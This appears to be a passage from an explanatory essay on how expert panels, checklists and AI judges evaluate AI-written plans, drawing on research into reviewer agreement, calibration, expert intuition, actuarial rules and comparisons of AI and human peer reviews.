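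Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI judge might differ from the doctors because it is closer to the truth. They tested 2025 models with simple instructions, so current models may agree more closely with doctors, but that agreement wouldn't show that the doctors were right.

### When disagreement is reasonable

Low agreement isn't always a fault in a panel. When reviewers score a plan to replace a hospital's records system, one may want to switch all the records in a single weekend, because running two systems side by side invites mistakes. Another may want to go ward by ward, because she once saw a weekend switch fail. Both approaches could be sound, and the scores would differ because the reviewers weigh the risks differently.

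Bornmann and colleagues quote two researchers who defend disagreement among reviewers. Bailar argued that too much agreement is a sign that reviewers are too similar and some are redundant. Langfeldt argued that low agreement may mean a panel is highly competent, because the panel represents a wide range of views about what makes research good. Adding the dialysis technician to the hospital's panel, for example, might lower its agreement.

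The defence is a good one, but a panel that scored plans at random would also disagree and could defend itself the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know where the disagreement comes from. Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification of noise by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is one judge being generally harsher than another. Pattern noise is a judge's particular reaction to particular cases, such as a dislike of weekend switches. Occasion noise is the difference between a judge's verdicts on the same case on different days.

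In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, which suggests that some applications were harder to agree about. Another 55.2% was unexplained, and because a reviewer normally scores an application only once, this part mixes lasting differences of opinion with passing moods and chance.

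A study could separate reviewers' stable differences of opinion from noise by asking the same reviewers to score the same plans again some weeks later, mixed in with new ones so that they are less likely to remember their earlier scores. Suppose different reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.34. If each reviewer's new scores have a correlation of 0.80 with their old ones, then 34% of the variation is shared, 46% is the reviewer's own stable view and 20% is noise, so most of the disagreement on the hospital's panel is real difference of opinion. If that correlation is only 0.40, then just 6% is a stable view and 60% is noise, so the reviewers disagree mostly because they can't reproduce their own scores.

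A stable view can still be a prejudice, so researchers should also ask the reviewers for their reasons and then give them the facts they disagree about. If the reviewer who prefers a single weekend changes her mind on learning that the pharmacy can't switch on a Saturday, the reviewers disagreed because she lacked that information. If both accept the same facts and still differ, they probably have different priorities, and the hospital can decide whose priorities it shares.

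Plans with seeded flaws would help here too, because experts should reject a plan that leaves the pharmacy checking an out-of-date allergy list, whatever their priorities.

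## When experts know how good their own judgement is

A hospital usually can't check whether its reviewers are right about a plan, so it may go by how sure they sound. If four members of a panel have mild doubts and the fifth is certain, the fifth will probably get her way. Deferring to her makes sense only if more confident reviewers are right more often.

Calibration is how closely judges' confidence matches how often they are right. As Plous explains in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, perfectly calibrated judges are right about 90% of the things they are 90% sure of, 80% of the things they are 80% sure of, and so on.

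Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that each of 50 plans is sound. If she is well calibrated, about 45 will be sound and five will be flawed. Now suppose only 35 turn out to be sound. The hospital then has 15 flawed plans, three times as many as it had prepared for. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a reviewer who really was right 90% of the time would do this badly in only about one in 14,000 sets of 50 plans. It would be much harder to tell with ten plans, because seven or fewer would be sound about 7% of the time even if her confidence was justified.

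Calibration is different from accuracy. Two reviewers might read the same 100 plans, 70 of which are sound. One gives every plan a 70% chance of being sound, which makes him perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between the plans. The other is 100% sure of 50 plans, of which 45 are sound, and 75% sure of the rest, of which 25 are sound. She is overconfident about both groups. But a hospital that used only the 50 plans she was surer of would get 45 sound ones, compared with about 35 if it picked 50 at random.

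Real forecasts can have the first reviewer's weakness. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* describes the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts as relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in accuracy and discrimination (the ability to tell wet days from dry ones).

Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that their confidence is justified. Five reviewers can all be 90% sure of their judgements on the same 50 plans and all be wrong about the same 15.

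### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler described American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that forecasters could do this reliably. Plous plots later data from the same two researchers beside data from physicians who estimated the chance that a patient had pneumonia. The forecasters' probabilities match the weather almost perfectly, while most of the physicians' estimates are too high.

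The physicians' data come from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009). The doctors made their estimates while treating real patients at an outpatient clinic. They overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded to differences in how well each symptom predicted it and appeared to allow correctly for how common the disease was. In this respect, they were more like the second reviewer than the first.

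The doctors may have been cautious because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Caution is a reason to act on a small risk, but not to estimate the risk as higher than it is.

Newer studies using written cases have found the same tendency. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, resident physicians, attending physicians, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after seeing test results. One of the cases was a woman with symptoms of pneumonia. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios.

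Telling physicians how common a disease is can improve their estimates. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* includes interviews with 25 physicians about a rarer pneumonia that affects people with weak immune systems. They typically overestimated its frequency by 16 percentage points before they saw the study's results and by 2 afterwards. The five who counted as experts on the disease had also overestimated it beforehand. However, the researchers had just told the physicians the answer, so the interviews don't show whether the improvement lasted or carried over to other diseases.

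### How extra detail raises confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the case history of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran. Eight were clinical psychologists, 18 were graduate students in psychology and six were undergraduates. They read the history in four parts, and after each part they answered the same multiple-choice questions about Kidd and said how sure they were of each answer.

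According to Plous, the psychologists and students got 26% of the answers right after the first part, when guessing would have got 20%, and their average confidence was 33%. As they read about Kidd's childhood, education and time in the army, their confidence kept rising, but their accuracy did not increase significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'.

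A panel could react to a long plan in the same way. Thirty more pages about the training schedule might make reviewers more confident that the hospital's move to a new records system will succeed, without helping them notice that the pharmacy still uses the old one. The comparison is limited because Oskamp's extra material may have contained little that would answer his questions, whereas some additions to a plan, such as a list of connected software, would help a panel a great deal.

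*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers an explanation for this kind of confidence, which is that people often feel sure because their information is consistent, whether or not it is any good. The hospital's plan is consistent throughout, with a budget that matches the schedule and a schedule that matches the table of risks. Leaving out the check creates no inconsistency, so nothing makes reviewers uneasy.

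Overconfidence also tends to be worst on the hardest tasks, according to a review of research up to 1980, whose summary Daily Speculations reposted in 2023 as *Calibration of Probabilities*. In one experiment that Plous describes, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but were 68% confident on average. People who are right more than 80% of the time often become underconfident instead. A panel is therefore likely to be most overconfident about the plans it finds hardest to judge. Training can't be relied on to fix this, since the review found that it improved calibration only to a limited extent.

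### When experience produces skill

Some experts deserve their confidence. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who found experts biased had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found them impressive had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change. In his theory, competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, temperament, skills and strategies.

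Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau listed livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts as experts who performed well. His list of experts who performed poorly had stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

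Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure. The two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The work must contain regular patterns that connect what the expert can see to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

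Rain forecasting meets both conditions. The forecaster states a probability and knows by the next day whether it rained. Nursing in newborn intensive care meets them too. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers drew out the signs the nurses were using, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature.

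A reviewer who dislikes a plan but can't say why may still be right, and the hospital should hear her out. But how strongly she feels isn't good evidence that she is right. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the officers' school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

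### Which reviewers learn how the plans turned out

A health services manager with 14 years' experience has probably seen many projects succeed and fail. Reviewing other people's plans on paper is a different task, and she may have had very little feedback on it. Kahneman was particularly interested in this problem, where professionals skilled at one task stay confident when they apply their knowledge to another.

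The table applies the two conditions to several kinds of reviewer. Its entries are based on how each job usually works, not on measurements of how well the reviewers perform.

| Reviewer and plan | When results appear | Does the reviewer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, plan for releasing an update | Minutes to days | Usually, because the same team deals with any failure |
| Anaesthetist, colleague's plan for an operation | Hours | Sometimes, especially if something goes badly wrong |
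| Dermatologist, colleague's treatment plan | Weeks to months | Seldom, unless the patient comes to her |
| Health services manager, move to a new records system | Days after the switch | At her own hospital, perhaps a few times in her career |
| Scientist, five-year research proposal | Years | Rarely, and a rejected proposal may never produce results |

Of these experts, the software engineer is most like a weather forecaster and the scientist is least like one. The scientist's case matters because developers want panels to judge AI-written research plans, and the main appeal of a panel is that it can judge a plan without waiting for the results.

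A long career in a field such as auditing may not be enough to develop expert judgement. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that ordinary work on many of the profession's tasks is unlikely to give people the experience that expert performance requires. Kahneman and Klein add that auditors who are good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Even weather forecasters are better at predicting routine rain and temperature than hail.

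Reviewers who do hear about results usually hear only about the plans they approved. Suppose 90 of 100 plans would succeed regardless of who reviewed them, and a reviewer approves 50 at random. She sees 45 of those succeed and concludes that she is right 90% of the time. She never learns that 45 of the 50 she rejected would also have succeeded, which means she was right about only 50 of the 100.

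The results she hears about may also be misleading. If a technician notices on the Saturday that the pharmacy is still connected to the old system and fixes it, the move succeeds and the reviewers never learn that the plan had a gap. A panel's approval may also bring a project better staff and more money, which make it succeed. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them.

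Researchers could measure plan reviewers' calibration directly by recording their confidence before anyone knows the outcome. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) did this with a national sample of US lawyers, who predicted their chances of achieving their goals in real cases. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* did it with doctors of different levels of expertise, who predicted survival, an unambiguous outcome.

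The number of plans needed would be an obstacle. It takes about 70 judgements made with 90% confidence to distinguish a reviewer who is right 90% of the time from one who is right only 80% of the time, allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing real overconfidence. Plous says that a reliable assessment across all levels of confidence takes hundreds of judgements. An engineer might review that many software releases in a year or two, but nobody oversees even 70 moves to a new hospital records system.

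### Ten dermatologists and an AI judge

Experience helps least with plans unlike any the panel has seen. An AI system may propose a treatment that none of the panel members have used, and judging it well would then require knowledge they don't have.

Sengupta and Panda (2025) may have come across an example in *Divergent Realities*. They wrote five difficult skin cases, including one about a frail elderly woman with a blistering disease and osteoporosis whose first steroid treatment had failed. Ten dermatologists in India and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, each wrote a treatment plan for every case. GPT-4 then rewrote all 60 plans in a similar style and length, and the researchers checked that no clinical information had changed.

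The dermatologists scored one another's plans and the models' plans from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the same plans with the same instructions:

| Author of the plans | Dermatologists' average score (rank of 12) | Gemini's average score (rank of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.97 (11th) | 8.20 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 7.38 (6th) | 7.30 (2nd) |
| The dermatologist whom colleagues scored highest | 8.17 (1st) | 6.20 (11th) |
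| All ten dermatologists | 7.48 | 6.79 |

The dermatologists preferred their colleagues' plans overall, while Gemini preferred the models'. The correlation between their rankings of the 12 authors was only −0.19, so Sengupta and Panda overstate the difference when they call it a "near-perfect inversion", which would require a correlation close to −1. Among the ten human authors the correlation was −0.04, so Gemini's opinion of a dermatologist's plans was unrelated to the other dermatologists' opinion.

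The human lead is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the dermatologists' plans an average of 7.62 and the models' plans 7.16, but the scores listed for individual authors average 7.48 and 7.18, which cuts the lead from 0.46 points to about 0.3. The comparison also covers only five cases. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0313 for both preferences, which is what a one-sided test gives if all five cases point the same way. A two-sided test would have given 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence against o3 in particular is somewhat stronger, since a separate analysis that allowed for differences between cases and raters gave a p-value of 0.012.

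Sengupta and Panda believe the dermatologists marked o3's plans down for departing from usual practice. In their view, o3 drew on recent research from around the world and proposed treatments that were unfamiliar to the panel or not yet widely available in India. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because the paper doesn't identify a single o3 plan that was both unfamiliar and better.

The opposite explanation is that Gemini gives higher scores to plans that resemble what an AI system would write. The AI reviewers in the Kavli study also scored AI plans well above human ones, although the human reviewers scored the two equally. Gemini comes from a different company than o3, so it wasn't scoring its own plans, but the two models probably learned from much of the same text. Sengupta and Panda suggest that Gemini scored o3's plans highly because it operates on "a similar data-driven logic".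 They mean this as a point in Gemini's favour, but two systems with similar training could just as well make the same mistake.

The dermatologists may also have been right about o3 for practical reasons. The scoring instructions listed feasibility as one of five criteria, and a drug that patients can't get is not a feasible treatment. But the experts were apparently also told to assume no constraints, so two careful dermatologists could have followed the instructions and given different scores.

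One dermatologist's plans ranked first with colleagues but 11th with Gemini. This gap might be due to chance, since Gemini scored each plan only once and each author had only five plans. Neither the unfamiliarity of AI plans nor a bias towards them explains it.

Patients' results could show whether the dermatologists or Gemini judged the plans better. For each condition, researchers would find pairs of plans that the two ranked in opposite orders, check that both plans were safe, and randomly assign similar patients to one or the other. For patients like the woman with the blistering disease, they would measure outcomes such as how soon new blisters stopped and whether the patient broke a bone. If the plans that Gemini scored higher worked better, the dermatologists had been penalising good treatment that they didn't recognise. If those plans worked worse, Gemini's high scores reflected a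 bias towards a certain kind of plan. If there was no difference, neither ranking would help much in choosing a patient's treatment.

Such a trial would be large. If 60% of patients recover on one plan and 70% on the other, a trial covering just one condition needs about 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A quicker study could test the unfamiliarity explanation on its own. Researchers would ask the dermatologists which treatments they had never used, show them the published evidence for each, and have them score the plans again. If o3's scores rose only for plans that recommended unfamiliar treatments with good evidence, unfamiliarity probably helped lower the original scores.

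### Recognising a plan that one could not have written

Defenders of panels can reply that experts can judge a plan without being able to write one. In Kahneman and Klein's chess example, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own, but those grandmasters could recognise that they were right "when led through it". Kahneman and Klein also describe a puzzle in which people look for one word connected to *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone who hears "sky" knows that it is correct.

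This reply probably holds for many plans. A manager who would never have thought of the dialysis machines will see at once why a plan mentions them. So a panel of ordinary specialists may be able to judge work by a system that is better than any of them.

The chess players, however, had somebody to explain the move to them. In the dermatology study, the models were instructed not to explain everything and to write only two or three sentences on what the doctor should do. If o3 had good reasons for an unusual treatment, the dermatologists probably never saw them. Sengupta and Panda conclude that AI systems should explain their recommendations, because experts are otherwise likely to reject a correct but unconventional plan.

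A fluent writer can also make a bad plan sound convincing. If explanations persuade experts to approve bad unfamiliar plans nearly as often as good ones, the experts' approval is weak evidence that a plan is good. This is less of a problem in the chess example, since a grandmaster who doubts a move can play out the replies on a board. To find out how serious it is for plans, researchers would have to give experts equally polished explanations of sound plans and of plans with deliberately added flaws.

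Experts must also bother to check their first impressions. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get the puzzle wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. If people skip a check that easy, an expert reviewing many convincing plans may well skip a harder one, such as telephoning the pharmacy.

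Recognition is least useful when a plan leaves something out. A reader can check "sky" against the three words on the page, but to notice a missing step she has to think of it herself, which the defenders hoped she wouldn't need to do.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a method for doing this deliberately, the premortem, which Klein developed. A team imagines that its plan has been carried out and has ended in disaster. Each member spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. The method draws on research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. It also makes doubts easier to voice. A premortem can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has, so it would help a manager who had half-forgotten about the pharmacy more than one who had never heard of a dialysis machine sending data to patient records.

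A panel can at least find out when it isn't qualified to judge a plan. Klein's weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resisted requests to judge matters outside their competence, and they knew which colleague to ask instead. Panels often make it hard for experts to decline by requiring a score from everybody. The EduPanel expert who commented that they didn't know enough biology still accepted the faulty video's explanation of meiosis. If the form had included an "I can't judge this" option, the researchers could have sent the video to a biologist.

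## Overall verdicts against scored checklists

The hospital can get a verdict on its plan from the reviewers in two ways. Each reviewer can weigh everything together and give an overall judgement, as GDPval's graders did when they ranked documents. Or the reviewers can rate features such as the timetable and the budget separately, and the hospital can combine the ratings by a rule it chose beforehand. Psychologists have compared these methods since the 1950s, and they call the first clinical or holistic judgement and the second actuarial or mechanical combination.

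### Clinical and actuarial judgement

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set off the debate with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He collected about 20 studies in which professionals and formulas had predicted the same things, such as whether prisoners would break parole. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. Meehl accepted professionals' impressions as data. A formula could include a psychologist's rating of a patient's anxiety, as long as the formula set the rating's weight.

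By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Science*, there were nearly 100 such studies, with much the same result. They considered a comparison fair only if both methods used the same information and the formula was tested on cases not used to build it. In one of their examples, judges used scores from a personality questionnaire to decide whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best judge was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

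A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgment. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two were about equally accurate. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage over more experienced experts, and its advantage was larger when the information included an interview. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in the most rigorous of the mental health studies they reviewed.

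Hiring is closer to reviewing plans, because a selector reads a file and predicts how well somebody will do. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues compared mechanical and holistic ways of combining candidates' information in hiring and university admissions. Mechanical predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for holistic ones. Holistic predictions were less accurate even when the experts making them knew the job and the organisation well.

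### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg, who had run the questionnaire study, calculated the weights on the questionnaire scores that best reproduced each psychologist's judgements. He then used those weights in place of the psychologist. On average, these models were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they were based on.

Dawes collected similar results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The table gives correlations with the true diagnosis in Goldberg's study, and with professors' later ratings of graduate students whom an admissions committee had assessed:

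| Method | Patients' diagnoses | Graduate students' later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The experts | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| A model of the experts | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| The same information with equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |

A model that imitates a reviewer's verdicts can outperform the reviewer because it is consistent. It always gives the same answer for the same scores, while the reviewer's verdict also depends on her mood and on the file she read before. For example, if her verdicts have a correlation of 0.8 with the model that best imitates them, the rest is noise, and the model's correlation with success is 0.50, then her verdicts' correlation with success will be 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.40.

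Equal weights did even better. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction but bad at combining them, and his method requires people only to choose the facts.

An automated grader trained on human verdicts also reproduces the human graders' consistent mistakes. If GDPval's graders never considered connected software, an automated grader that matched their verdicts perfectly would give it no weight.

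### Experts as observers

Expert judgement is a doubtful gold standard when researchers can measure the outcome itself. Suppose a hospital group has moved 50 sites to a new records system and recorded every lost test result. It should check its scoring rule against those records. If it used a panel's opinions instead, it would count the rule as wrong whenever the rule was right and the panel was wrong.

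But experts are still needed to produce the ratings that go into the rule. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated individual features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. Their ratings of the individual features did predict survival once Einhorn combined them statistically, so the doctors had noticed the signs that mattered but had combined them poorly.

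Panels for AI-written plans often ask experts for exactly the part that Einhorn's doctors did badly.

Suppose the hospital compares its polished plan with a plainer one. A reviewer rates five features of each from 0 to 10, and also gives an overall impression:

| Feature | Polished plan | Plainer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 9 | 7 |
| Staff training | 8 | 7 |
| Budget | 8 | 6 |
| Table of risks | 7 | 7 |
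| Check of connected software | 0 | 8 |
| Sum of the five ratings | 32 | 35 |
| Overall impression | 8 | 7 |

The reviewer prefers the polished plan, but the plainer one has the higher total. Her impressions are close to the averages of the first four rows (8.0 and 6.75), as if she had given the last row no weight. She may not have thought about connected software until she had to rate it on the form.

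A simple sum has its own weakness, because high ratings on other items can make up for a missing check. If revisions raised the polished plan's other four ratings to 10 each, it would score 40 and win without the check.

### What a checklist does for omissions

The form helped this reviewer because it named something the plan didn't mention. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested this kind of help on 119 reports of randomised trials submitted to medical journals. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed such a report. Each completed a short online training module, then assessed one report with an online checklist in half an hour at most.

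Eight of the checklist's nine domains came from CONSORT, a guideline on what reports of randomised trials should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. For the ninth, the reviewer checked the public trial register to see whether the authors had switched their main outcome. Experienced specialists in systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the trials on a question, supplied the right answers.

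The beginners classified 6.39 of the nine domains correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. They caught 86% of the incompletely reported CONSORT domains, against 20% for the usual reviewers, and 61% of the switched outcomes, against 11%. The usual process scored lower even though it had more reviewers per manuscript and Chauvin and colleagues counted a gap as caught if any reviewer had mentioned it.

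The beginners raised more false alarms, objecting to 39% of the complete domains, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. This is partly because the checklist counted a domain as incomplete if a single detail was missing. The specialists objected only to gaps that would hinder a systematic review.

The usual reviewers' score of 5.03 is lower than a reviewer would have achieved by never raising a concern. The published rates imply that about 40% of the CONSORT domains were incomplete, so such a reviewer would have classified about 5.5 of the nine domains correctly.

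The likelihood ratio for a pass makes the same point. If "passing" means that nobody objected to a domain, the value of a pass is:

usual review: 0.77 / 0.80 ≈ 0.96

checklist: 0.61 / 0.14 ≈ 4.4

When nobody objected, the chance that a domain was complete went from 60% to 59% with usual review and from 60% to 87% with the checklist.

This comparison disadvantages the usual reviewers, who had a whole paper to judge and may have noticed gaps they didn't think worth mentioning. The beginners had training and a single task as well as a checklist, so the study can't separate the effects of the three. The right answers also covered the same nine domains as the checklist. The study is therefore good evidence that a checklist helps people find the omissions it covers, but it didn't test for omissions the checklist's designers hadn't foreseen.

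### Rubrics for AI-written plans

AI developers call such a list a rubric. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. An AI system read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten features a plan for that goal should have. The model then wrote plans for the goals without seeing the rubrics. A copy of the original model graded each plan against its rubric and seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws", and the plan's score was the share of features that passed.

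This is a clever way to find out what a plan needs, because the people who finished the research have already discovered it. In one example from the researchers, about half the features restate requirements from the goal, and the rest are things the goal never mentions. A plan that lacks one of these unstated features has the kind of gap that premise 2 is about. But hindsight can also make a rubric too narrow. One item in the example requires a trial-and-error method, which looks like the original paper's solution, so a sound plan that used another method would lose the point.

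To test the training, 25 machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals:

| Question | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
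| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated, a drawback that the overall preference obscures. A laboratory with little money might reasonably choose the original model's plans.

The experts judged 84% of the rubric items to be necessary for a good plan, but the rubrics could still have omitted the most important item. The experts also graded leniently, giving credit for features that a plan addressed imperfectly. When a jury of three AI models used the same guidelines, its majority verdicts agreed only weakly with the experts' (a kappa of about 0.30).

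*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Forum AI, an organisation that builds automated evaluations. Staff start with experts instead of finished work, interviewing senior practitioners about particular AI answers and asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. They turn the recurring reasons into written standards, have other experts apply the standards to a set of answers, and adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.

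So far the team has tested the method on AI answers about the news, not on plans. When experts judged whether answers were neutral, their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, which is higher than on most of the panels discussed earlier. But the team revised its standards until experts could apply them consistently, so some of the agreement comes from removing questions on which experts differed.

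Goldfarb and colleagues take from Meehl and his successors the lesson that expertise is most reliable when it is made into an explicit procedure. This fits the evidence on single features. However, Meehl could use actual outcomes to settle who was right, while the AI judge's target is the experts' consensus. The whitepaper also takes a rather generous view of expertise, since it includes intelligence analysis among the fields whose experts may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, although Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the poor performers.

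### Two studies of AI-written peer reviews

Researchers who evaluate peer reviews face the same choice of method as those who evaluate plans. They can ask which of two reviews is better, or they can check each criticism.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, relied mostly on overall verdicts. They took 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same manuscripts. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the manuscript authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

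*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used another AI model, GPT-5.5, as its main judge. GPT-5.5 ranked the two reviews of each manuscript overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. A review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher regardless of which review came first. The AI reviews ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area.

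The human panel was much smaller. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI system. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgements. The result is striking even for ten pairs, and it is hard to attribute to AI models' preference for each other's prose.

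It is less clear which qualities of a review the editors could judge. The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors who hadn't read the papers as closely as the authors or reviewers couldn't assess the reviews' scientific depth. The sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays a similar criticism, that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. An editor can tell from the review alone whether it is clear, specific and constructive, but she has to know the paper to tell whether the review missed its worst flaw.

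GPT-5.5 also made its overall rankings from the reviews alone. In a later check it received the full manuscripts too, and Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. This partly answers the objection, but only for the AI judge.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took human reviews and reviews by three AI models of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and split them into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists from the relevant subfields spent 469 hours rating the criticisms one at a time. They decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether the correct ones were significant, and then whether the significant ones had enough evidence behind them.

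The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, was correct less often than the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest for each paper (86.2% compared with 92.3%), but its correct criticisms were more significant. On average, 60.0% of its criticisms passed all three tests at the highest level, compared with 48.2% of the best human's. An overall preference could not have shown this trade-off, which matters to an author who has to answer every criticism.

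The scientists' overall verdicts were less favourable to the AI models than their item scores. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human's for 48.6% of papers. The figure was only about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, although both were statistically level with the best human on the item scores. Kim and colleagues say the overall judgements closely track the item scores, which is true of GPT-5.2's lead over the other models but not of how the models compare with the best human.

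How the items are added up may explain much of the difference. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the best human reviewers wrote as many as they liked. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms got the top rating, but the best humans received more than twice as many top ratings (544 against 259). An author might well prefer the review with more good points. The scientists may also have been biased, since they seem to have known which reviews were which; the form asked them which AI reviewers matched the humans. Combining scores by a fixed rule makes verdicts consistent, but someone still has to decide whether the rule counts the share or the number of top-rated criticisms.

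The item ratings were not perfectly reliable either. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.28 because most criticisms were correct. They agreed on its significance 60% of the time.

The two studies differ on accuracy. King and Worthington report that incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human reviews, while the AI models in the *Nature* study were wrong more often than the best humans. The Harvard study used a newer model and different kinds of papers, so both results could be right.

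Kim and colleagues could also see what each reviewer had missed, because they checked the reviews item by item. About 26% of the AI models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that humans had raised. A hospital could compare lists of concerns in the same way to find out what its panel overlooks, which it can't do with a list of winners.

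### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to mechanical rules. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a psychologist knows he has just broken his leg. The psychologist should ignore the formula. Meehl replied that psychologists rarely have a fact as clear and decisive as a broken leg, so they should rarely overrule a good formula.

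Plans may contain broken legs more often than people's case histories do. Many weak factors influence how a patient or a student fares, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A plan can fail because of a single flaw. For example, no training schedule will compensate for a pharmacy using an out-of-date allergy list. The hospital should therefore build some of the broken legs into its rule, for example by failing any plan that scores below 5 on connected software, whatever its total.

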